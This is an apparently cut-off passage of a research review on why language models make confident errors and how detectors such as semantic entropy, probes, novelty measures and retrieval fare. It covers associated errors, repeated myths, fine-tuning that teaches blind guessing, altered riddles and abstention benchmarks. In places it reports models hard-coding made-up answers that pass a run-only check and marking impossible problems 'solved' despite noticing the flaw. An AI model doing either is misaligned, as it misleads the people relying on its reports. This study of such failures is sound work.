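The last row is in effect a simple novelty detector, because a person's monthly Wikipedia page views roughly measure how often the training data mentions them. Page views and the probability of the answer both fail on associated errors but work well on unassociated ones. Sampling five answers and checking whether they agreed gave AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.84. Results for a second model, Mistral 7B, followed the same pattern.

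Associated errors are mostly about well-known people. In the least popular of three groups of subjects, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated errors rose from about 1% of all errors in the least popular group to 29% in the most popular. Most errors about popular subjects were still unassociated, and so easier to detect, but a system that used popularity to decide which answers to trust would let through many associated errors.

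Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to refuse, using 1,000 errors of one kind, each paired with a refusal, and 1,000 right answers that it was supposed to keep. After training on unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind, 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it treated associated errors much like right answers. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for that kind to only 33%.

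### How far the sorting rule explains the result

Part of this result follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They call an error associated if the answer depends heavily on attention to the subject's name, so blocking that attention is bound to affect these errors. They acknowledge this, but point out that they also disturbed the hidden states of the subject's name and the hidden state at the last token, neither of which the sorting rule uses. Disturbing either one had a large effect on right answers and associated errors, and a much smaller effect on unassociated errors.

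The reply is only partly convincing, because all three interventions disturb the same chain of steps. If attention carries information from the name to the answer, corrupting the name's hidden states should change the answer too. The rule may also select confident errors. The probability of "Chicago" could fall by 0.75 only because it started high. When a model spreads its probability over dozens of cities, none has a high enough probability to fall that far. If the associated group consists largely of confident errors, confidence naturally can't distinguish them from right answers.

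The probes provide better evidence because Cheang and colleagues trained them on labelled examples of right answers and associated errors, so they could have used any difference between the two in the hidden states. The best probe reached only 0.69. This is above chance, so the hidden states contain some information about which of these answers are right, but it is too weak for a dependable filter. Cheang and colleagues tested two fairly small base models on short factual prompts, and did not test verbalised confidence.

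### How a common association can outweigh the right one

An association can lead a model to a wrong answer even when the model has the information it needs. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with an act called the All-Stars. Both men fit the first clue, but the second rules out Clapton. The model still chose Clapton, possibly because its training text links him to the label more strongly than it links Stewart.

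Tong and colleagues describe this as a competition between two learned associations, one leading to the right answer *r* and the other to the wrong answer *w*. Under their assumptions, the odds of the right answer are proportional to

[*π*(*r*) / *π*(*w*)] × [*P*(*q* | *r*) / *P*(*q* | *w*)]

Here *π* is how common each association is in the training data, and *P*(*q* | ·) is how likely the query *q* is given that association. Suppose the wrong association is ten times as common as the right one, but the query is four times as likely given the right one. If nothing else matters, the odds of the right answer are 4 to 10, and the model gives the wrong answer a probability of about 71%.

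They tested the first factor by training three models further on text about 50 pairs of fictional people. The people in each pair shared some facts, but the text mentioned one of those facts more often for one person than for the other. As this imbalance grew, all three models increasingly favoured the person they had seen with the fact more often, although it was true of both. The size of the effect varied about tenfold between models. The experiment shows that frequency alone can shift an answer, which a comparison of famous and obscure people can't establish.

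Frequency is only part of the explanation. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined the first token of wrong answers from eight open models. They averaged each model's final hidden states over many questions and found that this average already favoured the wrong token over the right one in 67% to 82% of failures. The advantage correlated with how common the tokens are in ordinary text. But removing the frequency-linked direction from the hidden state made the right token rank first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% after a random change of the same size.

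### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

Cheang and colleagues didn't test whether the model could answer the same questions correctly in another prompt. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers to questions the model could answer correctly in another prompt. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave the right one six times in a plain question-and-answer format, once by always taking the most likely token and five times by sampling. They then asked the same question inside a longer prompt. One version began with a child asking for help with a school project, and another described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test.

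The new prompts led to errors on roughly 2% to 20% of the questions, depending on the model, the dataset and the prompt. Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were still on the confident side of the threshold.

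Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were more overconfident. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, compared with at least 0.9 for about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters was at least as confident in its errors as the version with 9 billion.

The table shows three of their examples, each from a different instruction-tuned model.

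| Question | Answer in the plain format | Answer after the child's request | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was the publisher of the third *Harry Potter* book? | Scholastic Inc | J.K. Rowling | 0.99 |
| What gas does concentrated hydrochloric acid give off? | Hydrogen chloride | Hydrogen gas | 0.98 |
| Who played the mother in *Lost in Space*? | June Lockhart | Molly Parker | 0.89 |

In the first example, the model appears to have replaced the publisher with the name most closely associated with the book. The third isn't really an error, because Molly Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake. In another of the paper's six examples, "species richness" is marked wrong, although it is the standard term for the number of species in an area. Simhi and colleagues removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors with automatic filters, but some right answers evidently remained, so the true rate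 of confident errors is probably somewhat lower than they report.

On trivia questions, the instruction-tuned Mistral repeated its confident errors across two prompts more often than chance would predict. Of the confident errors that occurred under either prompt, 36% occurred under both, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size and 14% for the model's least confident errors. In the base models, the overlap differed much less between the most and least confident errors.

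A novelty detector fitted to plain trivia questions might flag the child's request as unfamiliar. That would be of little use, because the same request came before every answer, right or wrong, and right answers outnumbered errors by at least four to one.

### Falsehoods that people repeat

Training data sometimes repeats a wrong answer many times, and a model that learns to predict what people write can learn that answer too. TruthfulQA, a benchmark that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2022, tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. As *CHORD* (2026) explains, each question comes with a list of accepted answers and a list of known false ones, and a fluent, common answer may count as wrong. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) gives examples, including the myths that ostriches bury their heads in sand and that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

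These errors tend to be stable. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in several equivalent formats. On TruthfulQA, the formats differed only in the order of the example questions in the prompt. The largest model from each of six families scored between 20% and 39%, and changed its choice between formats on 17% to 23% of the questions. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark, the same six models were about as inaccurate, but five of them changed their choice on at least half of the questions. Most errors on TruthfulQA therefore persisted across formats, while many on Med-HALT looked like guesses. Rewording the TruthfulQA questions might have revealed more variation.

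Ganesh and colleagues also compared the averages of four uncertainty scores, including perplexity and entropy, for right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, none of the four differed significantly. All four differed significantly between answers that stayed the same across formats and answers that changed. The comparison used only one pair of averages per model, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship with correctness. Still, the results suggest that these scores mainly measure how stable an answer is, regardless of whether it is true.

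The models in this test came out between 2021 and 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current model repeats a myth. A high TruthfulQA score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret. The benchmark's questions and answers have been public for years, so the model may have trained on them. True answers may also be recognisable from their wording, since a sentence that debunks a myth usually contains "no" or "not". *Judging by the Cover* tries to remove such cues from truthfulness benchmarks by writing false answers that also contain negations.

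Models can also consistently favor wrong answers to questions that don't involve well-known myths. Tong and colleagues sorted 500 errors on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, partly by asking each question again without its accompanying documents. Without the documents, the model clearly preferred the wrong answer to the right one in 47.6% of cases. In only 2.4% of the errors did the model have the right fact but give answers that varied from sample to sample.

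### Why repeated sampling misses a stable error

Suppose a system asks a model each of these questions ten times and computes the discrete semantic entropy. The answers are invented.

| Question | Ten sampled answers | Entropy | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris (10) | 0 | Right |
| What do frightened ostriches do? | Bury their heads in sand (10) | 0 | Wrong |
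| When did a small town's library open? | 1911 (4), 1912 (3), 1908 (2), 1921 (1) | 1.28 | Wrong |

An entropy threshold of 0.5 rejects the guess about the library, but no threshold can accept the answer about Paris and reject the one about ostriches, because both have an entropy of zero. More samples don't solve this. If the model gives the myth with probability 0.99, there is about a 90% chance that all ten samples repeat it, and a thousand samples would only estimate the 0.99 more precisely. A novelty detector probably won't flag the ostrich question either, since the myth is common in ordinary text.

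How often this happens depends on which errors researchers count. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that LLaMA 3 8B Instruct gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its errors on SQuAD. The paper proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, so that sampling can reveal it. This could help when a model is guessing but always makes the same guess, though it is less likely to help when the model has thoroughly learned a myth.

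The rate is much higher among confident errors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of models, each a base model and a tuned version trained further to follow instructions and match human preferences. They counted a wrong answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. They then sampled ten new answers to each question that a tuned model had confidently got wrong. For 68.4% of these errors, all ten samples repeated the same wrong answer.

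The further training made confident errors 10 to 35 times as common, partly because it raised confidence in general. With Mistral 7B, 11% of the base model's answers would pass a threshold of 0.95, and about 4% of those would be wrong. For the tuned model, 25% would pass, and a quarter of those would be wrong. Semantic entropy also became worse at ranking answers, with its AUROC falling from 0.78 for base models to 0.51 for tuned ones. But in the comparison of recent commercial and open models described earlier, which all had such training, semantic entropy had AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.79.

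Many of these stable errors were about fairly obscure subjects, with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month. So a model that repeats an answer hasn't necessarily seen the fact often, and a novelty detector might catch some of the errors that sampling misses.

Rewording the question reveals some errors that sampling alone would miss. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested two models with up to 30 paraphrases of each question, several instructions and several sampling settings. With ten paraphrases, at least one version of the prompt produced the right answer for 62% of the questions the model originally got wrong. For 36%, every version produced a confident wrong answer, though not necessarily the same one. Kim and colleagues call these persistent errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary arbitrarily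 between samples.

When Kim and colleagues told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of persistent confident errors fell from 36% to 4%. In most of the other cases, the model now expressed uncertainty in at least one version of the prompt. The remaining persistent errors were harder to detect, and uncertainty-based detectors missed half of them on average.

### Checking answers against outside evidence

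To catch the myth that frightened ostriches bury their heads in the sand, a system could check the model's answer against an encyclopedia. If the entry describes ostriches running away or lying flat on the ground instead, the system can withhold the answer. Because this check uses a source outside the model, it can catch the error even when the model's confidence is high.

Tong and colleagues measured how much such a source can help. They asked a model to choose between two scientists, using only questions for which a separate test had shown that the model knew the relevant facts. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.518. A fact-checking program that received full profiles of the scientists and compared the evidence for both reached 0.926. These conditions were close to ideal, because the profiles contained the facts needed to settle each question. On school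 maths problems, the same program scored 0.506, because calculation errors are hard to check by looking up facts.

The benefit is smaller when a system has to find the evidence itself and correct the answer. Kim and colleagues compared 14 methods for detecting or correcting errors. Only those that used external knowledge corrected a clearly meaningful share of the persistent errors, about 20%. They corrected more of the errors that a reworded prompt could also fix. Methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty corrected about 4% of the persistent errors.

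Retrieval can also introduce variation. When Ganesh and colleagues added a Wikipedia search to their models, more answers became consistently right. But some errors that had been stable now changed with the wording of the question, because different wordings retrieved different articles. A search can also return pages that repeat the myth, which would support the wrong answer.

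## Unfamiliar inputs answered confidently and unreliably

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) open *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by asking DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author. They told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each reply was only a date, so a reader who saw just one would have had no warning that it was unreliable, though a system that compared all three would have detected the disagreement.

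A model can sound certain while its probability is spread over many answers. It can also concentrate its probability on one answer that its training hardly supports, and then sampling repeatedly won't reveal that the answer is unreliable.

### Probabilities compare continuations

Softmax makes token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With two possible tokens, logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* that softmax therefore discards the strength of the evidence behind an answer. Suppose a model saw one question three times in training and another 3,000 times, with the same three answers appearing equally often for each. It could give every answer to both questions a probability of a third, although it has far more experience with the second.

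A model can also assign a low probability to its answer because it has learned many correct ones. When LLaMA-2 was prompted to name a president, its most likely first token had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been right. When prompted about the future of the universe, it gave one hypothesis a very high probability, which Ma and colleagues attribute to the model having learned only one. A threshold on MaxProb could therefore reject the answer about the president and accept the one about the universe.

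Their remedy is to use the logits before softmax. They take the *K* largest, *α*₁ to *α*ₖ, and compute the model's lack of evidence as

*K* / Σ (*αᵢ* + 1)

This gives 0.05 for logits of 20 and 18, and 0.033 for 30 and 28, so it separates the two cases. It is less clear whether logits measure the amount of evidence. The usual training loss depends only on probabilities, so adding 10 to every logit leaves it unchanged. Ma and colleagues rewrite the loss to show a term that restrains the logits, but they do this by adding and subtracting the same quantities, which can't introduce a new penalty. Larger logits might still correlate with more experience for some other reason.

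Users can't see the logits of many commercial models. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) instead uses the logits of a second, open model that reproduces the commercial model's responses. Those logits presumably also reflect what the second model itself learned.

Normalisation explains why a high probability needn't mean strong evidence, but it doesn't by itself make a model confident. A model with no information about a person's birthday could give each of the 365 dates a probability of about 0.3%, and almost any confidence score would flag its answer as uncertain. For the model to answer confidently, something other than normalisation has to concentrate the probability on one continuation.

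### The answer a model falls back on

Fine-tuning can supply that push. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the fact that fine-tuning data often asks about things the base model never learned. The model can't easily connect such a question to its answer, but it can still lower its training loss by learning which responses tend to go with unfamiliar questions. The best single response distribution for all of them is

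*P*ᵤₙf = argmin over *P* of Σ *L*(*P*, *sᵢ*)

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar examples, *sᵢ* is the label or reward for example *i*, and *L* is the training loss. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess" and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a question is unfamiliar. If half the unfamiliar multiple-choice examples have the answer B and half have C, the best blind guess is 50% B and 50% C. Its average loss is log 2, or 0.69, compared with 1.39 for spreading the probability evenly over four options.

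They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B several times, changing only the labels on the unfamiliar examples. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, one version's labels on these examples were split equally among the four letters, and another's were only B and C. Both models gave the right letter a higher probability than the others on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second's approached 50% each for B and C, whatever the right answer was.

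One experiment compared three sets of training labels for trivia questions. A model trained on the right answer to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" on the unfamiliar examples increasingly said that instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions, and its replies didn't adapt to familiarity. The refusals therefore had to be on the questions that the base model couldn't answer.

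Reinforcement learning had the same effect through its rewards. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. Abstaining scored −3 in one version and 0 in the other. A blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining in the first version but worse in the second. In the second version, answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%. The model trained on the first version increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, while the model trained on the second increasingly abstained.

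They also fine-tuned models to judge whether an answer to a question was right, which makes them correctness predictors. Half of the familiar training examples were right answers and half were wrong. If the unfamiliar examples were all right answers, the models' predictions on unfamiliar test cases shifted towards "right", even when the answers were wrong, and if they were all wrong answers, the predictions shifted towards "wrong". A correctness predictor can be highly confident about unfamiliar material simply because of how its few unfamiliar training examples were labelled.

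This matters when a judge supplies the rewards for training another model. Kang and colleagues trained one judge on biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5, which contained many true statements that Llama 2 could not check, so the judge learned to overrate unfamiliar claims. They trained another on Llama 2's own output, where statements about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so it learned to rate them low. The table shows the average share of true statements after training with each judge.

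| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Judge trained on GPT-3.5's text | Judge trained on the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the ordinary model described a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious judge wrote that it was a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but closer to the truth.

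The experiments give good evidence of cause and effect because only the labels and rewards changed. However, they used one fairly small model trained for narrow tasks, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account fits entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones.

They also measured familiarity in an unusual way, which for trivia meant counting the wrong answers among 12 samples from the base model. This measures correctness, since a common question that the base model gets wrong counts as unfamiliar. The test questions also came from the same collections as the fine-tuning data, so a detector that used those collections as its reference distribution should have classified every test question as familiar.

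### Facts seen once in training

Base models, which have had no fine-tuning, also make things up. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often this happens with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's.

The bound uses the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose a corpus states Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times, and two other people's once each. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the rate is 20%. Alan Turing showed that this share estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. About 20% of further birthday questions from the same source should therefore be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model may well remember the two birthdays it saw once, but they matter because they indicate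 how many others are missing.

For *N* training examples and at least *E* possible wrong answers to each question, the bound says that, with probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

There are 364 wrong birthdays for each person. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million training examples, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the error rate must be at least 18% minus *δ*. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to about 8% minus *δ*.

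The last term, *δ*, measures a kind of miscalibration. It compares how often the model assigns more than a certain probability to its own output and to real training text. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could lower its loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but has a large *δ*. The bound therefore applies to base models that imitate their training data well, and doesn't show that every language model must hallucinate.

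The result also doesn't predict confident errors. A calibrated base model that has never seen the birthday should spread its probability over many dates, so its guesses should have low probabilities. The result explains why the model gives a date at all. Kalai and colleagues point to later training to explain why deployed models often give one confidently.

In programming tasks, the form of an answer reveals little about how well supported it is. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (2026) tested three low-cost models on writing programs for 992 problems from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical puzzles. Some programs contained a written-in answer instead of computing one. These answers were right 44.3% of the time on problems 1 to 100, which are presumably the most discussed online, but only 0.1% of the time from problem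 401 onwards.

A monitor that checked only whether the programs ran would have rated the worst ones highest. Programs with made-up answers returned something for almost every request. Programs written to compute the answer returned one least often and sometimes ran out of time, but only they were right at a substantial rate. One kind of program, which generated its answers from the problem's number, finished in microseconds and never crashed, but was wrong in all 792 cases.

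### Scoring that rewards a guess

If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They argue that developers who optimise models for such tests train them to guess confidently instead of abstaining.

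They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. On average, a model with 80% confidence would lose a point by answering, while one with 95% confidence would gain half a point. A model therefore scores better by abstaining when its confidence is below the target.

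The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much benchmarks influence what developers do. Kang and colleagues' reward experiment supports one step in the argument, because changing only the reward for abstaining turned a model that guessed into one that abstained.

Evidence also suggests that later training makes confidence less reliable. Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than their base models. It attributes this to the additional training, since the result held whether or not the prompt used a chat format.

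A model's stated confidence can be high even when its token probabilities are not. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions with ten options each. The models got 16% to 29% right, but their stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than their token probabilities. The gap was largest where the probabilities were widely spread, which was a usable warning that the user didn't see.

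### Altered versions of well-known problems

When one detail of a familiar riddle is changed, a model can confidently answer the original riddle instead. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second Friday to Monday, so the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday. They made 30 such pairs of original and changed riddles and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

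The models averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions, while 100 people averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Memory seems to be part of the reason. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and measured how closely it could reproduce the rest. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version.

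All nine models answered without extended reasoning, so the averages probably understate what current systems can do. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled most of the altered riddles. But extra reasoning doesn't always help. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites maths problems so that they ask for a different quantity. In one example, a model correctly worked out the new answer, −1, then changed it to 20, the answer to the original problem, reasoning that a number of feet couldn't be negative. Models returned the original answer more often on older benchmarks than on newer ones, as would be expected if the older problems were in their training data.

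The change can even reverse the right answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) altered the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant should switch doors, so that the contestant should stay. Several models still recommended switching. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered a famous question about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate. The original asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and many people wrongly choose the second. The altered version states that she is active in the movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement, so the second answer is correct.

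These inputs contain new requests in almost entirely familiar words, so a detector based on perplexity or phrase counts would have little evidence that they are unfamiliar. Perplexity did poorly even on the one-word changes in Nik Khah's sentences from novels.

Few of these experiments measured confidence, but Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) did in *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. They wrote 100 medical questions that resemble common exam questions but contain a detail that rules out the usual answer. One describes a patient with no brain who takes a drug that prevents clotting, which would normally suggest a brain bleed.

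The researchers ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days, and measured confidence by how often the answers agreed. The four best models were overconfident and got 48% to 52% of the questions right, while five physicians averaged 66%. Smaller models were less accurate and even more overconfident. On the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs for 40% of the questions and right in at least 11 for 45%, so only 15% had a more even mix of right and wrong answers. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the questions were designed to make them fail, so the error rates are a poor guide to how models perform in ordinary medical use.

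A larger medical test shows the same errors in later models, although it measured only accuracy. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases by replacing the findings that pointed to one disease with findings that pointed to another. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the original cases correctly. On the altered versions of those cases, it kept the old diagnosis 51.9% of the time and gave the new one about 29% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis 60.9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 43.0% of the time. Physicians approved 96% of a sample of the pairs, so faulty cases can't explain many of these errors.

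The newest models do much better on at least one test of this sort. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) changed one detail in each of 30 solvable mechanics problems to make it impossible, for example by loading a beam beyond its collapse load. They didn't warn the models that a problem might be flawed, but they required every reply to end with "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 problems. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2.

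Skill at solving the problems doesn't fully explain the difference. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 ordinary problems and rejected 28 of the impossible ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. Sonnet 5 often did the calculation that exposed the flaw, then drew the wrong conclusion from it.

Three other recent Claude models missed 12 of 90 impossible problems between them. In 11 of those replies, the model pointed out the flaw, solved a corrected version and still marked the original as "solved". Software that read only the final status would have missed the warning in the reply. Yang and Wang later let four models choose "flawed" instead of "cannot solve" and asked them to explain the defect. Three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

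### Which kinds of novelty lower confidence

Unfamiliar input often lowers a model's confidence. MaxProb falls when a news story fits none of a classifier's topics, and a model usually gives its answer a low probability when it has to guess about an obscure person. But the drop can be too small, as it was for Kamath and colleagues' reading model on questions from outside SQuAD.

Models also state less confidence about obscure subjects, but the adjustment is coarse. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models typically rated their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence had no correlation with the subject's fame (−0.005) and only a weak one with whether the model knew the particular fact (0.134). Over all subjects, GPT-4o's confidence correlated more with fame (0.312) than with knowledge (0.211), while Claude's correlated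 about equally with both. Unfamiliar facts about famous people are therefore risky, because the name can raise a model's confidence beyond what its knowledge justifies.

Misspellings have a modest effect unless there are many of them, as the entropy scores in the children's-story experiment showed. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares this kind of novelty with misleading familiarity by testing small models on whether one sentence follows from another. One of its datasets, HANS, contains pairs that share most of their words but differ in meaning. For example, "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" doesn't imply "The lawyer thanked the judge".

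Adding typos to 20% of the characters in an ordinary dataset lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Its calibration error rose by 0.030, which could be chance. Larger models changed fewer of their answers. At every model size, the miscalibration on clean HANS pairs was greater than the shifts caused by typos and other surface changes. In one of two answer formats, typos slightly reduced the calibration error on HANS, perhaps because they broke up the matching words that misled the model, though this reduction could also be chance.

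Memorisation can raise confidence further. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports a calibration error of 0.204 for a model that had over-memorised its fine-tuning examples, compared with 0.145 for a normally tuned one. Most of the over-memorised model's predictions had a confidence above 0.9. So novelty is most likely to lower confidence when nothing the model has learned suggests an answer. When an unfamiliar question closely resembles a familiar one, the model's confidence may come from the resemblance.

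### Models that decline to answer

Some current models have become much better at not guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark of difficult factual questions that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Even the best models scored only slightly above 0 in the first results, which Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company that made the benchmark, published in November 2025. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the company released in October 2026. The newer version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the gain can't be due to an easier test.

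The benchmark also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The lowest rate is 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it didn't get right. High accuracy evidently doesn't mean that a model will decline to guess. The 4% figure needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%.

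Newer models don't always abstain more often than older ones. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it must answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

When a model says "I don't know" more often, its remaining errors are mostly confident ones, and a correctness predictor has to catch those. In the study of reworded questions described in the previous section, Kim and colleagues tested seven uncertainty-based detectors on two small models that were allowed to say "I don't know". The detectors' average score, where higher means a more likely hallucination, was 0.57 for questions that the model never answered correctly and on which it admitted uncertainty in at least one version of the prompt. The average was 0.42 for confident errors, whether or not rewording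 could fix them. If a benchmark counts "I don't know" as an error, flagging replies that already warn the user can raise a detector's measured performance.

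## What a model's internal activations reveal: recognition or correctness

A model can decline a question about an obscure person only if the name produces different activations than a famous person's name would. Researchers can measure that difference before the model writes anything. The difference may indicate only whether the model recognises the person, which would make it a kind of novelty detector, or it may predict whether the model will answer correctly.

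### How a model separates known names from unknown ones

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this difference in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from a public database and had the model complete facts about each one. They labeled a name "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and dropped the rest.

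They then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activation at the last token of each name into features. They scored how well each feature detected unknown names by taking the share of unknown names on which it was active and subtracting the share of known names. A feature active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 for players. Reversing the subtraction gave the scores for known names. To find features that worked for every kind of name, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. One is active on known names such as "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown names such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

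Each feature has a direction *d* in the space of activations, so researchers can strengthen it by replacing an activation *x* with *x* + *αd*, where *α* sets how much of *d* to add. This is called *steering*. Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the two-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model refuse nearly all of them, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly. In one case, it made the model give an invented answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously refused to discuss. The effects were weaker in two larger models. The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations.

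The same directions affect how the model retrieves facts. Some of its attention heads copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more strongly to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction weakened that attention even for known names.

These features describe the name, so they don't show whether the model has learned the particular fact a user wants. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for features whose activations differed between right and wrong answers, excluding refusals. In an earlier Gemma model, the best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. It is also active on text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

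### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how recognition leads to an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Its *attribution graphs* show which features strengthen or weaken which others for a given prompt.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him. This apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which had been activated by features that respond to almost any chat prompt, so refusal seems to be the model's default. When asked about Michael Jordan, the model replied "Basketball", because features for Jordan activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random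 sport, such as chess.

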